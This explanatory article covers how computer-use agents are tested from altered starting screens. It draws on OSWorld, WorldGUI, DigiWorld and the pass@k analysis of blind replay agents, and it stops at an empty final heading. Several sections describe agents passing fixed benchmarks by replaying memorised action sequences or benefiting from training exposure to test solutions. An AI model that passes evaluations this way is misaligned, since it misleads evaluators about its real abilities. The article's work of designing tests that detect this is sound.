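# Testing computer-use agents from changed starting screens: memorised procedures and live screenshots

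## What does a computer-use agent see when a task begins?

A computer-use agent, or GUI agent, is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface. It receives screenshots and responds with mouse clicks, keystrokes or touches. People use such agents to fill in forms, edit spreadsheets and move files between applications. Researchers evaluate them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with an automatic test of success.

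Most benchmarks start a task from the same screen every time. This makes results repeatable, but it also lets an agent succeed by following memorised steps, even if it ignores the screen. Testers can check for this by changing the starting screen while keeping the goal the same. How much the test reveals depends on what information the agent has when it chooses its first action.

### From instruction to click

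The agent starts with a screenshot and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "save this document as a PDF". The model behind the agent answers with an action. *Learn from Weaknesses* (Kim, Kim and Hwang, 2026) splits that answer into three parts: reasoning about the current situation, a short description of the intended action, and an executable command, such as a left click at a pair of coordinates. A control program carries out the command, takes a new screenshot and passes it to the model for the next action. This repeats until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps or time.

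Testers differ in how much they show the model and how long they let it run. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that spans desktop computers, phones and the web, provides the current screenshot and the three most recent steps with their screenshots. It allows up to 300 steps on a single device. Some agents also receive an accessibility tree, a structured text description of the buttons, menus and fields on screen. The main *OS-Omni* experiments leave it out because many applications provide an incomplete tree or none at all.

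Suppose the document is open in a word processor whose File menu contains an "Export to PDF" command. If the menu is closed, the agent clicks File, sees the command in the next screenshot, and clicks it. Now suppose the menu is already open in the first screenshot, perhaps because the user began the job and then handed it over. In most programs, clicking the title of an open menu closes it, so an agent that clicks File out of habit ends up further from the goal. If it then clicks where the command usually appears, without checking the new screenshot, it hits the text of the document.

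### The state behind the screenshot

Researchers usually describe this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step with incomplete information. Five of its components matter here.

- The state, $s_t$, is everything about the machine at step $t$: windows, files, settings, the contents of the clipboard, programs running out of sight.
- The observation, $o_t$, is what the agent receives of that state, normally one screenshot.
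- The action, $a_t$, is the click or keystroke that the agent sends.
- The transition, $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, gives the probability of each next state. It is a probability because pages load at their own pace and programs sometimes hang.
- The reward is a number for how well things went. In a benchmark it is the score for the task.

Clicking File opens the menu if it is closed and closes it if it is already open, so whether the click helps depends only on the menu's state.

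A screenshot can show an open menu, but much of the computer's state is not visible, which is why Kim and colleagues treat the problem as partially observable. With the word processor's menu closed, for example, the PDF may already exist in a folder that no window displays, or the clipboard may hold a paragraph that the user cut and has not yet pasted. These states can produce exactly the same screenshot, yet a later step may depend on the difference between them. The agent cannot tell them apart by studying the screenshot more closely, so it has to do something to find out, such as opening the folder.

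In one borderline case from OSWorld, the benchmark that developers most often cite for desktop agents, the task is to copy an image from the desktop to the cursor's position in a document. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) explains that the set-up program puts the cursor on the ninth line by pressing the down key eight times. The agent needs to know where the cursor is to complete the task, but the only sign of it in a screenshot is a thin line that, in many programs, blinks on and off.

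Hidden state also causes trouble at the end of a task. Shen and colleagues inspected agents' runs and found frequent errors in which the interface looked right but the agent had not saved the result, or had saved it in the wrong form. In their mock banking application, one agent submitted the same transfer twice.

Agents get around part of the problem by keeping a record. Write $q$ for the instruction and $h_t$ for the history, meaning all earlier screenshots and actions:

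$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

The agent's policy $\pi$, its rule for choosing what to do, then takes three inputs:

$$a_t = \pi(q, o_t, h_t).$$

At the first step, the agent's record $h_0$ is empty, so all it can know about this particular machine comes from the instruction and one screenshot. It has to fill in the rest from its general knowledge of computers. At a later step, an agent that opened the File menu itself can infer from $h_t$ that the menu is open, even if it misreads the new screenshot. The agent therefore relies more on the screenshot to handle a changed starting screen than to handle a similar change later, when its record may already explain what is on display.

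### How OSWorld prepares and marks a task

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents 369 tasks in real applications on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. Many testers drop the eight that depend on Google Drive and run the other 361. Each task runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset to a saved state. A configuration file for each task prepares the machine before the agent gets its instruction and starts work. When the agent stops, an evaluation script retrieves files or settings from the machine and compares them with what the task requires.

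The first screenshot may show a bare desktop or a program with a file already open. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark, gives the example of a presentation open in LibreOffice Impress, with a request to duplicate the last two slides. In another task, the spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom and the user complains that the cells are too big. These details are part of the starting state, which is everything about the machine when the task begins, visible or not. The default start is the single starting state from which a benchmark normally runs a task. A changed start is a different starting state with the same goal and the same test of success. WorldGUI, another desktop benchmark, deliberately uses changed starts.

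OS-Omni follows a similar order across several operating systems. Its software first restores a clean copy of the machine, then writes the data the task needs, and then arranges the applications the agent will see. Shen and colleagues include the first stage because agents routinely alter files, accounts and settings, and these changes would otherwise carry over into the next run.

Even so, a default start can vary more than its designers intend. In OSWorld, the word processor sometimes had not finished loading the document before the eight presses of the down key, so the task began from the wrong position. In July 2025, XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, whose set-up program waits for files to open. Live websites are harder to control. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks rely on data from the internet, so their difficulty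 can change from month to month.

The marking looks only at where the machine ends up. Shen and colleagues write this for OS-Omni as

$$R(\tau) = g(s_T),$$

where $\tau$ is the whole run, $s_T$ the final state and $g$ the evaluation script. OSWorld works on the same principle, and an agent that reaches the target by an odd route loses nothing. In the menu example, $g$ would look for a PDF with the right contents in the right folder. An agent that closed the menu by mistake, noticed, and opened it again would get full marks as long as it finished within the step limit. This is a sensible way to judge usefulness, since the user wants the file and doesn't much care about a wasted click. But it means that the success rate, the share of tasks whose final state passes the check, records habitual mistakes only when the agent fails to recover from them.

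### Scores from the default start

Agents now do very well by this measure. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results dated 7 August, ranks Intelligence-Indeed Agent first at 90.2%. This system can write code as well as click. Among models that work without code actions or an accessibility tree, Claude Fable 5 leads with 86.0%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 83.4%. Each figure comes from a single run of up to 100 steps per task. R&D World (2026) collected the developers' own figures, which are close, with 85.0% for Fable 5 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5. When Xie and colleagues introduced the benchmark, their human testers completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model completed 12%.

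More recent models do at least as well on similar tasks. On the 48 Linux tasks in OS-Omni, Gemini 4 Argon completes 95.8%, GPT-6 Astra 89.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 85.4%, compared with 74.6% for people who had not seen the tasks before. On iPhone tasks, the same three models complete between 19% and 42%, compared with 75% for people. The high scores are therefore limited to particular platforms, and agents look strongest on Linux desktops.

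Developers have begun to report results on harder tests. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 72.6% on an offline portion of OSWorld 2.0, the successor to OSWorld. That score includes credit for partly finished tasks, so it is not directly comparable with the scores above.

A score of 86% or 90% is not necessarily a measure of how well an agent reads the screen. Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, a window for typed commands, and that in another 30% typed commands or short programs can replace much of the clicking. It also judged about 10% of the tasks to be seriously faulty, which probably leaves little room above the current top score. How an agent works through a task also matters, and *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) tracks this by dividing more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% by that measure,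 compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. This closer marking revealed failures such as clicking mistakes and actions irrelevant to the subgoal, but it did not vary the starting screen.

### Habit and evidence

An agent can base its actions on knowledge of how software usually works or on what the screen shows now, and it struggles if it lacks either one.

General knowledge is necessary because most of what an interface can do is hidden from view. When the File menu is closed, the screenshot doesn't show where the export command is. An agent that didn't know such commands tend to be under File would have to open menus one after another. When Xie and colleagues examined the failures of early models, they attributed most of them to a lack of this operational knowledge and to poor grounding. Grounding means finding the place on the screen that an intended action refers to. Training on a specific application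 still helps smaller models. Kim and colleagues specialised two of them, one program at a time, and raised their average success on eight groups of OSWorld tasks by 11.6 and 11.1 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from more accurate clicking, since the training corrected grounding errors as well as gaps in operational knowledge.

An agent needs to see the current screen because general knowledge describes the usual case, and the machine may be in a different state. For example, an agent that knows how menus work knows that clicking File shows the commands if the menu is closed and hides them if it is open, but only the screenshot shows whether the menu is open.

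A memorised procedure is a sequence of steps taken from training, a tutorial or an earlier run and followed whatever the screen shows. From the default start, an agent following one makes the same first click as an agent that reads the screenshot. Even blind replay, in which a program repeats recorded actions without looking at the screen, would begin correctly. The difference shows up once the menu is open, so a memorised procedure can be identified by behaviour. Take two starting states $s$ and $s'$ for the same task, with screenshots $o$ and $o'$ that visibly differ, and suppose that action $a$ advances the task from $s$ but not from $s'$. The agent follows a memorised procedure at that step if it chooses $a$ in both cases. Because most models pick their actions partly at random, a tester would in practice repeat the trial and compare how often $a$ occurs from each state.

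The definition requires a visible difference between the two states to keep it fair. If both states produced the same screenshot, no agent could respond to the change on its first move.

In this definition, "the same action" means the same step, whatever its coordinates. Suppose the window has moved to the right and the File menu is open. An agent that finds the word File in its new position and clicks exactly on it has used the live screenshot to decide where to click, but not whether to click. It has still taken the habitual action, because the step is still "click File". Accurate grounding therefore does not prove that an agent has taken account of the situation.

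Existing ways of sorting errors can miss this. Kim and colleagues compare a small model with a stronger one and record a planning error when the two choose different kinds of action, such as typing and clicking. They record an execution error when the models choose the same kind of action but differ in the details. With the menu open, the stronger model would click "Export to PDF" and the weaker one would click "File". Both actions are left clicks, so this would be recorded as an execution error even though the weaker model was wrong about what to do next.

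The definition applies whatever the cause. The agent may have overlooked the open menu, or it may have described the menu correctly in its reasoning and clicked File anyway. The definition also applies to single steps. If an agent closes the menu, sees in the next screenshot that the commands have gone, and opens it again, the first action followed a habit and the second responded to the screen.

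## Can an agent pass a benchmark without looking at the screen?

An agent can pass OSWorld without looking at the screen if another agent has already solved the tasks. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) built a script of about one megabyte that repeats recorded actions and never receives a screenshot. It scored slightly higher than the model whose actions it repeated.

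### Recording and replaying a run

The Meta team ran a leading model on each benchmark and recorded its actions from one successful run of each task. Their replay agent finds the recording for its task and sends the same clicks, taps and keystrokes in the same order. The recordings are small because each action is short. In *OSWorld*, for example, an action is a piece of Python code for pyautogui, a library that controls the mouse and keyboard.

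| Benchmark | Source model | Model's success rate | Replay agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

OSWorld and the Android phone benchmark MobileWorld start each task from one fixed state. DigiWorld, the team's own Android benchmark, varies the task's details, the app's data and appearance, and the opening screen.

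The half-point lead on OSWorld is about two tasks and could easily be chance, but the script lost nothing by ignoring the screen. The lead on MobileWorld is larger, about eight tasks, but D'Oro and colleagues tested only 96 of the benchmark's 201 tasks. Of the other 105, 40 needed outside services for which the team had no credentials, 57 relied on servers that were unstable on its machines, and 8 failed every time because of a fault in a shopping app. Leaving these out may have helped the replay agent, since recordings tend to fail when outside services change, but some of the remaining 96 tasks still use live websites.

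### Why a recording can beat the agent that made it

Computer-use agents often solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) measured this on OSWorld with Agent S3, a control program, running GPT-5. Over ten runs, the agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but all ten times on only about 36%. It therefore had mixed results on about 42% of tasks. If a recording of a successful run works every time, a replay agent can solve all of those tasks reliably.

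The 78% figure is a pass@k score, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. D'Oro and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a replay agent's expected success rate equals the source agent's pass@k.

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the source agent solves task $i$ in a single run, and suppose it makes $k$ independent runs from the same starting state. The probability that all of them fail is $(1-p_i)^k$. In every other case there is at least one success to record. Now suppose the software is deterministic, so that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The recording then succeeds whenever the replay agent uses it, which gives

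$$P(\text{replay solves task } i) = 1-(1-p_i)^k.$$

Averaging over all $N$ tasks gives the replay agent's expected success rate:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] = \text{pass@}k.$$

If the source agent solves a task with probability 0.4, three independent runs all fail with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$. The replay agent therefore solves the task with probability $1 - 0.216 = 0.784$, nearly double the source agent's success rate, without any new ability.

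All of the gain comes from tasks that the source agent solves some of the time. If the source agent always solves two tasks in five and never solves the others, a replay agent built from its runs will also score 40%, however many runs are available. But if the source agent has some chance of solving each task, enough runs will bring the replay agent's expected score arbitrarily close to 100%. For a task with a 5% success rate, 45 runs give about a 90% chance of recording at least one success.

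D'Oro and colleagues argue from this that pass@k is a poor way to report results for computer use. Researchers devised it for programs that write code, where a tester can generate several candidates and keep one that works. Testers can do something similar with a computer-use agent by resetting the virtual machine, so pass@k does indicate what an agent can sometimes achieve. But users usually can't reset what an agent has done, so if it sends money to the wrong person, succeeding on a second attempt doesn't recover the money.

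### What a recording needs in order to work

The proof requires a recorded success, an identical starting state and deterministic software. Real desktops meet the last two conditions only approximately.

In *Lost in Recovery*, a study of agents' ability to undo mistakes, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) replayed successful runs on OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows, and kept only those that succeeded three times in a row. On average, 64.4% of their cases passed this test. Each case was a step within a run, and a long run could supply several, so this is not the percentage of tasks that passed. On OSWorld, about 70% of the cases from Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed, but only 18% of those from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much smaller model. These failures occurred even with a ten-second wait after each action to let the screen settle.

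These losses seem hard to reconcile with a replay score of 71.1%. If 30% of recordings failed, a script built from a single round of runs with 70.6% success would score only about 50%. Bang and colleagues required three successes in a row, which is stricter than requiring one and may partly explain the gap. D'Oro and colleagues may also have taken recordings from several rounds of runs, which would have covered more than 70.6% of the tasks. They don't report $k$, so their OSWorld result is consistent with the pass@k formula but doesn't test it precisely.

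Timing is one common reason recordings fail. If a dialog box opens a second later than it did in the original run, a click meant for the box lands on the window behind it. *GUI-HARVEST* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists other differences that can change what an action does, including which window is active, whether text is still selected and whether an unrelated dialog has appeared.

Changes to the screen that leave the buttons in place can affect an agent that looks at the screenshot, but they wouldn't affect a replay agent. The clock in the corner, for example, changes the screenshot but not where a click lands. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the OSWorld desktop in two out of three runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average success rate fell from 70.2% to 67.5%, while GPT-5 and Kimi 2.5 showed no clear change.

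Dates cause more serious problems for recorded clicks. Epoch AI quotes an OSWorld task that asks for hire cars available at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month. The 10th is a Tuesday in November 2026 and a Thursday in December, so a click recorded on the correct date in November's calendar selects the wrong date in December's. Another task asks for the cheapest hotel in New York "next weekend", so the answer also depends on prices at the time.

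Live websites can fail in ways that a recording can't handle. XLANG Lab found that some sites had added CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that check whether a visitor is human, or blocked the test machines' network addresses, while others had changed their layout. If a button has moved, an agent that reads the screen may still find it, but a recorded click goes to where the button used to be.

Hidden state can matter even without websites or a graphical interface. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that agents operate through code. At first, 42 of the replays passed all their checks, but 68 did when Liu and Lu reset the random-number generator before each step.

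Removing this kind of variation makes comparisons between agents fairer, but it also makes blind replay easier. The benchmark in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) has 1,800 tasks on ten simulated websites, with fixed data for each task and fully deterministic software. For *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), researchers switched off automatic updates and notifications, and human annotators confirmed that the recorded steps used in its tests repeated faithfully. A benchmark can keep comparisons fair without making blind replay easier by using deterministic software and deliberately varying where each run begins.

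### Replay from varied starts

Suppose the tester in the earlier example now chooses among six equally likely starting states, and a recording works from only one of them. The replay agent's chance of success falls to

$$\frac{1}{6}\left(1-0.6^3\right) = \frac{0.784}{6} \approx 0.13.$$

An agent that reads the screen and keeps its 0.4 success rate from every start now does about three times as well as the replay agent. More recordings from the original start can raise the replay agent's chance of success to one in six at most. A separate recording for each start doesn't help a blind agent, because it would have to look at the screen to know which one to use.

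There is a similar drop on DigiWorld, where Claude Opus 4.6 completes 45.7% of the tasks and the replay agent completes 6.9%. If the team had recordings for at least 45.7% of the tasks, at most about 15% of those recordings worked when replayed. Outside disturbances probably didn't cause the failures, because the apps run without external services and testers can reset them exactly.

The drop may also come from changes to the request, which DigiWorld varies along with the screen. One run may ask the agent to send $50 to Alice and another to send $200 to Bob. A recording of the first payment would fail the second request even if the app opened on exactly the same screen, because the replay agent ignores the details of the instruction as well as the screenshot. The 6.9% result therefore shows that replay fails under the combined variations, but not how much of the drop would remain if testers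 changed only the starting state.

The replay agent's few successes came from simple navigation tasks, such as logging out or opening the contact list, where the relevant button stays in the same place in every version of the app. It almost always failed tasks that depend on the data, such as searching or filtering. In the AI Engineer talk *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), D'Oro said that some tasks may be "repeatable by nature" and that a tester probably wants to see a small remaining score.

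Some desktop tasks are repeatable because they can be done entirely from the keyboard. One of Epoch AI's examples from OSWorld asks the agent to install an extension in a code editor from a named file, which takes a single typed command. A recording that opens a terminal with a keyboard shortcut and types that command should work wherever the other windows are.

Many benchmarks vary too little to rule out that an agent is replaying recorded actions. D'Oro and colleagues reviewed ten earlier benchmarks and judged that five keep their tasks fixed and four vary only details such as names or dates. Only OpenApps, a set of simulated apps, varies several features independently. Two of the five fixed benchmarks run on live websites or apps, where replaying recorded actions would be less reliable.

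### What a high score leaves open

Command-line agents provide separate evidence that a high score doesn't require reading the screen. They work through typed commands and short programs, so they can inspect files and settings without a picture of the desktop. *WeaveBench* (2026) tested one on OSWorld without access to the screen's pixels, and it matched an agent that used the same model with screenshots. Another AI agent judged both sets of results instead of OSWorld's own evaluation scripts.

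In *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026), two command-line agents scored lower on OSWorld-Verified than the same models did as ordinary computer-use agents. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 54.0%, or 71.8% after an audit, compared with 78.7% for the same model as an ordinary computer-use agent. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 scored 49.9%, or 68.5% after the audit, compared with 78.0%. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found that command-line agents on phones were competitive with leading GUI agents on MobileWorld and AndroidWorld and took far fewer steps.

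Unlike a replay agent, a command-line agent can respond to the current state of the machine. If someone has renamed a file, the agent can list the folder and see the new name. Its success shows that a task doesn't require screenshots, but not that the agent is following a memorised procedure.

D'Oro and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks largely measure whether an agent knows the correct sequence of actions. The replay experiment alone doesn't establish that, because it shows that the recorded actions are enough to pass but not how Claude Opus 4.6 found them. The model received screenshots and had to choose coordinates that hit the right buttons, and the replay agent reused those choices. The model may have worked them out from the screen, remembered similar runs from its training, or done some of each. D'Oro and colleagues also make a more cautious claim, which the evidence supports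 better: a score from a fixed start mixes skill with any exposure to the test's solutions during training.

The DigiWorld result is evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 does more than repeat fixed actions, since the model succeeded over six times as often as replays of its own recorded actions. It could still have been partly following memorised steps, using the screenshot only to find each button.

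## How can a starting screen be changed while the task stays the same?

DigiWorld's results can't isolate the effect of the starting screen. To do that, a tester has to keep the request fixed and change only the state of the machine. *WorldGUI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, first posted in February 2025 and revised in 2026) does this for ten widely used desktop and web applications. Before an agent takes over, a script clicks or types in the program so that the same task begins from a different state. Zhao and colleagues call these scripted steps pre-actions.

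### From tutorial video to changed start

Four student annotators built WorldGUI from popular YouTube tutorials, which they cut into clips of between 30 seconds and three minutes. For each clip, they wrote a user query (the instruction the agent receives) and prepared a project file, such as a spreadsheet or slides, so that every attempt would begin with the same content. An agent based on GPT-4o then drafted a plan from the video and the query. An annotator watched the video, carried out the task and corrected wrong or missing steps in the plan. The annotators used the corrected plans to design pre-actions, and checked by hand that each task was still solvable afterwards.

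One of the corrected plans, for an Excel task, is to select cells A1 to K1, click the Merge & Center button and click OK to confirm. Agents never see these plans, but in the main tests they get the words of the tutorial, which are close to a written copy of the default procedure. When the starting screen changes, parts of that procedure no longer fit. WorldGUI therefore tests whether an agent will depart from instructions it has just received, as well as from habits it may have picked up in training.

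The benchmark has 611 tasks, made up of 111 base tasks and 500 changed versions of them. That averages about 4.5 changed versions per base task, although Zhao and colleagues describe five. The applications are Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Adobe Acrobat, the code editor VS Code, Windows Settings, File Explorer, the VLC media player, YouTube and a web browser. Tasks take six steps on average, from about four in Word to about eleven in VLC.

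The pre-actions are themselves replayed blindly. The paper's example is a line of Python that right-clicks at (800, 400) without checking what is there. This works only if the program looks the same every time, and Zhao and colleagues keep the screen resolution and display scale fixed. A slow-loading file could still make a pre-action miss, as sometimes happened with OSWorld's set-up program.

Resetting the machine between runs is a bigger worry. WorldGUI uses an ordinary Windows installation instead of a virtual machine, and relies on the project file to restore the starting state. A fresh copy of a spreadsheet removes the last agent's changes to it, but for Settings, File Explorer and VS Code, which account for 169 of the 611 tasks, the listed project file is just the program itself. One Settings task is to turn on Storage Sense, a Windows feature that clears out unneeded files. If an agent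 succeeds, the next run begins with the feature already on unless someone switches it off. Zhao and colleagues point out that most software remembers the user's last configuration.

### Add-step, trim-step and adjust-step

Zhao and colleagues sort the changed starts by their effect on the plan:

- With an add-step change, the program opens somewhere unrelated to the task, and the agent needs extra steps to get back.
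- With a trim-step change, the pre-actions have already completed some of the steps.
- With an adjust-step change, a small detail differs, such as which tab is in front or whether an unrelated drop-down menu is open. Usually the agent needs no new steps.

About half of the changed versions are add-step (255), followed by adjust-step (130) and trim-step (119). These counts total 504, not 500, so a few versions may appear under two types. File Explorer has few adjust-step versions because its interface is simple.

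In the Excel task, the Home tab, which contains the Merge & Center button, is open by default. One pre-action opens the Data tab, which hides the button, so the agent has to click Home before it can merge. Another selects A1 to K1, which completes the first step of the plan. A third selects A2 to K2, one row too low, so the selection looks almost right. In a fourth version, a pop-up window is open and the agent has to close it.

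The type of change depends on the plan as well as the pre-action. Clicking a different tab is one of the paper's examples of an adjust-step change, but in the Excel task it requires an extra step. If the plan had already included "click Home", the same pre-action would not have changed the plan. This makes the types hard to compare, because their tasks differ too.

A changed start may also have no effect until the agent's second or third action. In a PowerPoint task, the agent has to set the words "US SUBMARINE DAY" on the first slide to font size 40, and a pre-action has opened the Animation tab. The right first action is still to select the text, as it is from the default start. The agent then has to click Home to reach the font controls. By this point it has a record of its own first step, but not of the Animation tab being opened, because the pre-action did that. A tester who compared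 only first clicks would see no difference between the two starts.

Zhao and colleagues say the pop-up examples are meant to make agents close the window by "replanning the task based on the visual screenshot", not only by using inherited knowledge or the tutorial. Whether a changed starting screen achieves this depends on what happens to an agent that doesn't replan.

### What would happen without looking

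The table gives the likely behaviour of two hypothetical programs from WorldGUI's changed starts. One is a blind procedure that carries out the default plan for each task, clicking where each button normally is. The other is a screen-reading agent that examines every screenshot and makes no mistakes. The table's entries are predictions from how such programs usually work, not measured results.

| Task and changed start | Blind procedure | Screen-reading agent | Do the outcomes differ? |
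|---|---|---|---|
| Merge A1 to K1; Data tab open | Selects the cells, then clicks whatever the Data tab has in the place of Merge & Center | Selects the cells, clicks Home, merges | Yes |
| Merge A1 to K1; A1 to K1 already selected | Selects them again, merges | Merges at once | No, apart from one wasted step |
| Merge A1 to K1; A2 to K2 selected | Selects A1 to K1, which replaces the old selection, and merges | Does the same | No |
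| Merge A1 to K1; pop-up open | Clicks on the pop-up, or on a sheet that doesn't respond | Closes the pop-up, then follows the plan | Yes, if the pop-up blocks or covers the sheet |
| Set text to size 40; Animation tab open | Selects the text, then clicks an animation control | Selects the text, clicks Home, sets the size | Yes |
| Add a note to slide 2; slide 3 showing | Clicks slide 2, adds the note | Does the same | No |
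| Choose a command from a drop-down menu; menu already open | Clicks the menu, which closes it, then clicks where the command was | Clicks the command | Yes |
| Turn on Storage Sense; a drop-down list covers the System button | Clicks where System should be and hits the list | Closes the list, then clicks System | Yes |

The blind procedure succeeds from three of these eight starts. It always selects A1 to K1 and always clicks slide 2, whichever cells were selected or slide was showing at the start.

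The starts with A2 to K2 selected and with slide 3 showing can mislead only an agent that looks at the screen. Zhao and colleagues selected the wrong row because an agent might glance at it, assume the selection was already done and merge the wrong cells. They also expected that an agent shown slide 3 might skip the click on slide 2, since slide numbers are hard to read in a screenshot. An agent that never looks at the screen passes both versions, so a lower score on starts like these probably means that the agent misread the screen, not that it followed a memorised procedure.

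An average over the four changed starts for the Excel task could be misleading. The blind procedure always succeeds from the default start. From the changed starts, it succeeds when A1 to K1 or A2 to K2 is selected but fails when the Data tab or the pop-up is open, so its score drops from 100% to 50%. The procedure never reads the screen, but a tester who saw only those two scores might conclude that the agent had handled half of the changes by reading it.

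A blind procedure would do even better if it always pressed Escape and clicked Home first. From the default start, these extra steps change nothing, since no pop-up is open and Home is already in front. From the changed starts, Escape closes many kinds of pop-up, and clicking Home brings back the Merge & Center button. The procedure could therefore succeed from all four changed starts without taking a screenshot. Such a procedure is plausible, because many tutorials include a click on the Home tab whether or not it is already in front.

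An agent that uses the screenshot only to locate the next button would notice something wrong if the Data tab were open, because it would look for Merge & Center and not find it. That would give it a reason to reconsider. If the drop-down menu were already open instead, the menu's title would still be in view, so nothing would prompt the agent to depart from its memorised steps. Both starting screens make blind replay fail, but the open menu is the better test of an agent that combines memorised steps with accurate grounding.

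### Steps that are safe to repeat

The difference between the open menu and the selected cells comes down to what happens when someone carries out a step twice. Write $T(s,a)$ for the state that follows when an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and assume that the software is deterministic. Some steps are safe to repeat, because the second time changes nothing:

$$T(T(s,a),a) = T(s,a).$$

Selecting a fixed range of cells is like this, and so is clicking a tab or entering a font size. Other steps work like a light switch, and the second time undoes the first:

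$$T(T(s,a),a) = s.$$

Clicking a menu's title usually works this way, as does the Bold button.

A trim-step change carries out $a$ in advance, and a blind procedure then repeats it. If $a$ is safe to repeat, the procedure still reaches the right state and continues successfully. If $a$ is a switch, repeating it undoes the pre-action, and the next step starts from the wrong state. A tester who wants to expose a memorised procedure this way should therefore choose a switch. Selecting cells is safe to repeat, so starting with A1 to K1 already selected can reveal only a wasted step, which Zhao and colleagues treat as lost time.

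Other steps accumulate when repeated. Each press of the down key moves the cursor another line, and adding an item to a shopping basket again may increase the quantity. Whether repeating such a step fails the run depends on how strictly the benchmark marks it. If the evaluation script only checks for a payment to the right person, two identical payments will pass. The mock applications that Shen and colleagues built for OS-Omni log events such as submitted checkouts and transfers, so the evaluation script can detect duplicates. With that log, a start in which one of several payments has already gone through can distinguish an agent that checks what has been done from one that makes every payment regardless.

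A pre-action should not complete the whole task. In Excel, for example, Merge & Center is a toggle, so clicking it on merged cells separates them. If a pre-action merged A1 to K1, the blind procedure would undo the merge and fail, while a screen-reading agent would see that nothing was left to do. The test would distinguish these two, but an agent that did nothing would also pass.

In *Trace2World*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) guard against this problem in the simulated phone apps they build for training agents. They launch each task, take no action, and require that the agent gets no reward or credit for progress. The same check can catch data left over from an earlier run, such as the Storage Sense setting that is already on.

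### Requirements for a good test

A changed start shows whether an agent is responding to the screen only if the goal and the test of success stay the same, so the instruction must mean the same thing from both starts. "Merge A1 to K1" does, but "merge the selected cells" would become a different task if a pre-action selected another row. If a pre-action altered the document itself, for example by merging A2 to K2 by mistake, the tester would have to decide whether the agent should undo the change, and the original evaluation script might not check for it. Changes to the selection, the active tab or the open menus avoid this problem. In WorldGUI, four participants with software backgrounds ran the tests and recorded the results, so consistent marking also depends on them applying the same standard to every version of a task.

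The task must also remain solvable. Zhao and colleagues checked each pre-action manually, and people completed most of the changed versions, which suggests that the check worked. For OS-Omni, Shen and colleagues ran a known solution from each prepared start and confirmed that the evaluation script accepted the result. They then checked that the script rejected failed attempts. This is more reliable than inspecting the start, because it tests the start and the script together.

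Wang and colleagues automated the screening by having a stronger model try each newly generated task four times, and set aside the tasks it never solved. Human annotators later attempted a sample and could solve 194 of 200 tasks that had passed the screening, but also 36 of 400 that had not. Automatic screening is therefore practical for hundreds of starts, but it rejects some valid ones. These may well include the starts that are hardest for current models, which a tester would most want to keep.

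The change must be visible, and preferably hard to overlook. Selecting cells A2 to K2 instead of A1 to K1 only moves an outline down one row and alters a few small cues, such as the cell reference in the corner. An agent that misses these differences may be bad at detecting small details, even if it doesn't rely on a memorised procedure. An open menu or a different tab changes much more of the screen, so it is a fairer test of whether the agent relies on one.

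Finally, the changed screen must require a different action, so that the habitual one no longer advances the task. Moving a window doesn't do this, as the earlier example showed. Changing the screen resolution doesn't either, though Shen and colleagues provide that option partly to stop agents from relying on memorised pixel positions.

Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction between WorldGUI and benchmarks such as GUI-Robust, which alters the layout and appearance of the interface. WorldGUI keeps these the same and changes how far the task has progressed. The distinction is useful but slightly blurred, because both benchmarks include pop-ups, and closing a pop-up adds a step however the pop-up is classified.

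A tester could check most of these requirements with three short runs from each changed start:

1. An agent that does nothing should fail. If it passes, the goal has already been met or the marking is faulty.
2. The default plan, carried out blindly, should fail. If it passes, the start can't tell a memorised procedure from a response to the screen.
3. A plan corrected for the new start should succeed. If it fails, the task may no longer be solvable.

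WorldGUI would suit the blind run well because every base task already has a human-checked plan, although Zhao and colleagues use those plans only to design the pre-actions. A version that begins with Escape and Home would also be worth trying. This test would rule out the starts with the wrong row selected or the wrong slide showing, but they could still be useful in a separate measure of careful reading. It is unknown how many of the 500 changed versions would remain, and until that is settled, an average over all of them will mix several kinds of failure.

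Even a start that meets every requirement may not affect the success rate, because an agent can recover from a wrong click. WorldGUI allows up to $4N+1$ attempts per task, which gives the agent chances to recover; Zhao and colleagues set $N$ by application type. To detect the mistake, a tester has to record which action the agent took at the first step where the two starts required different actions.

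### Starts taken from real work

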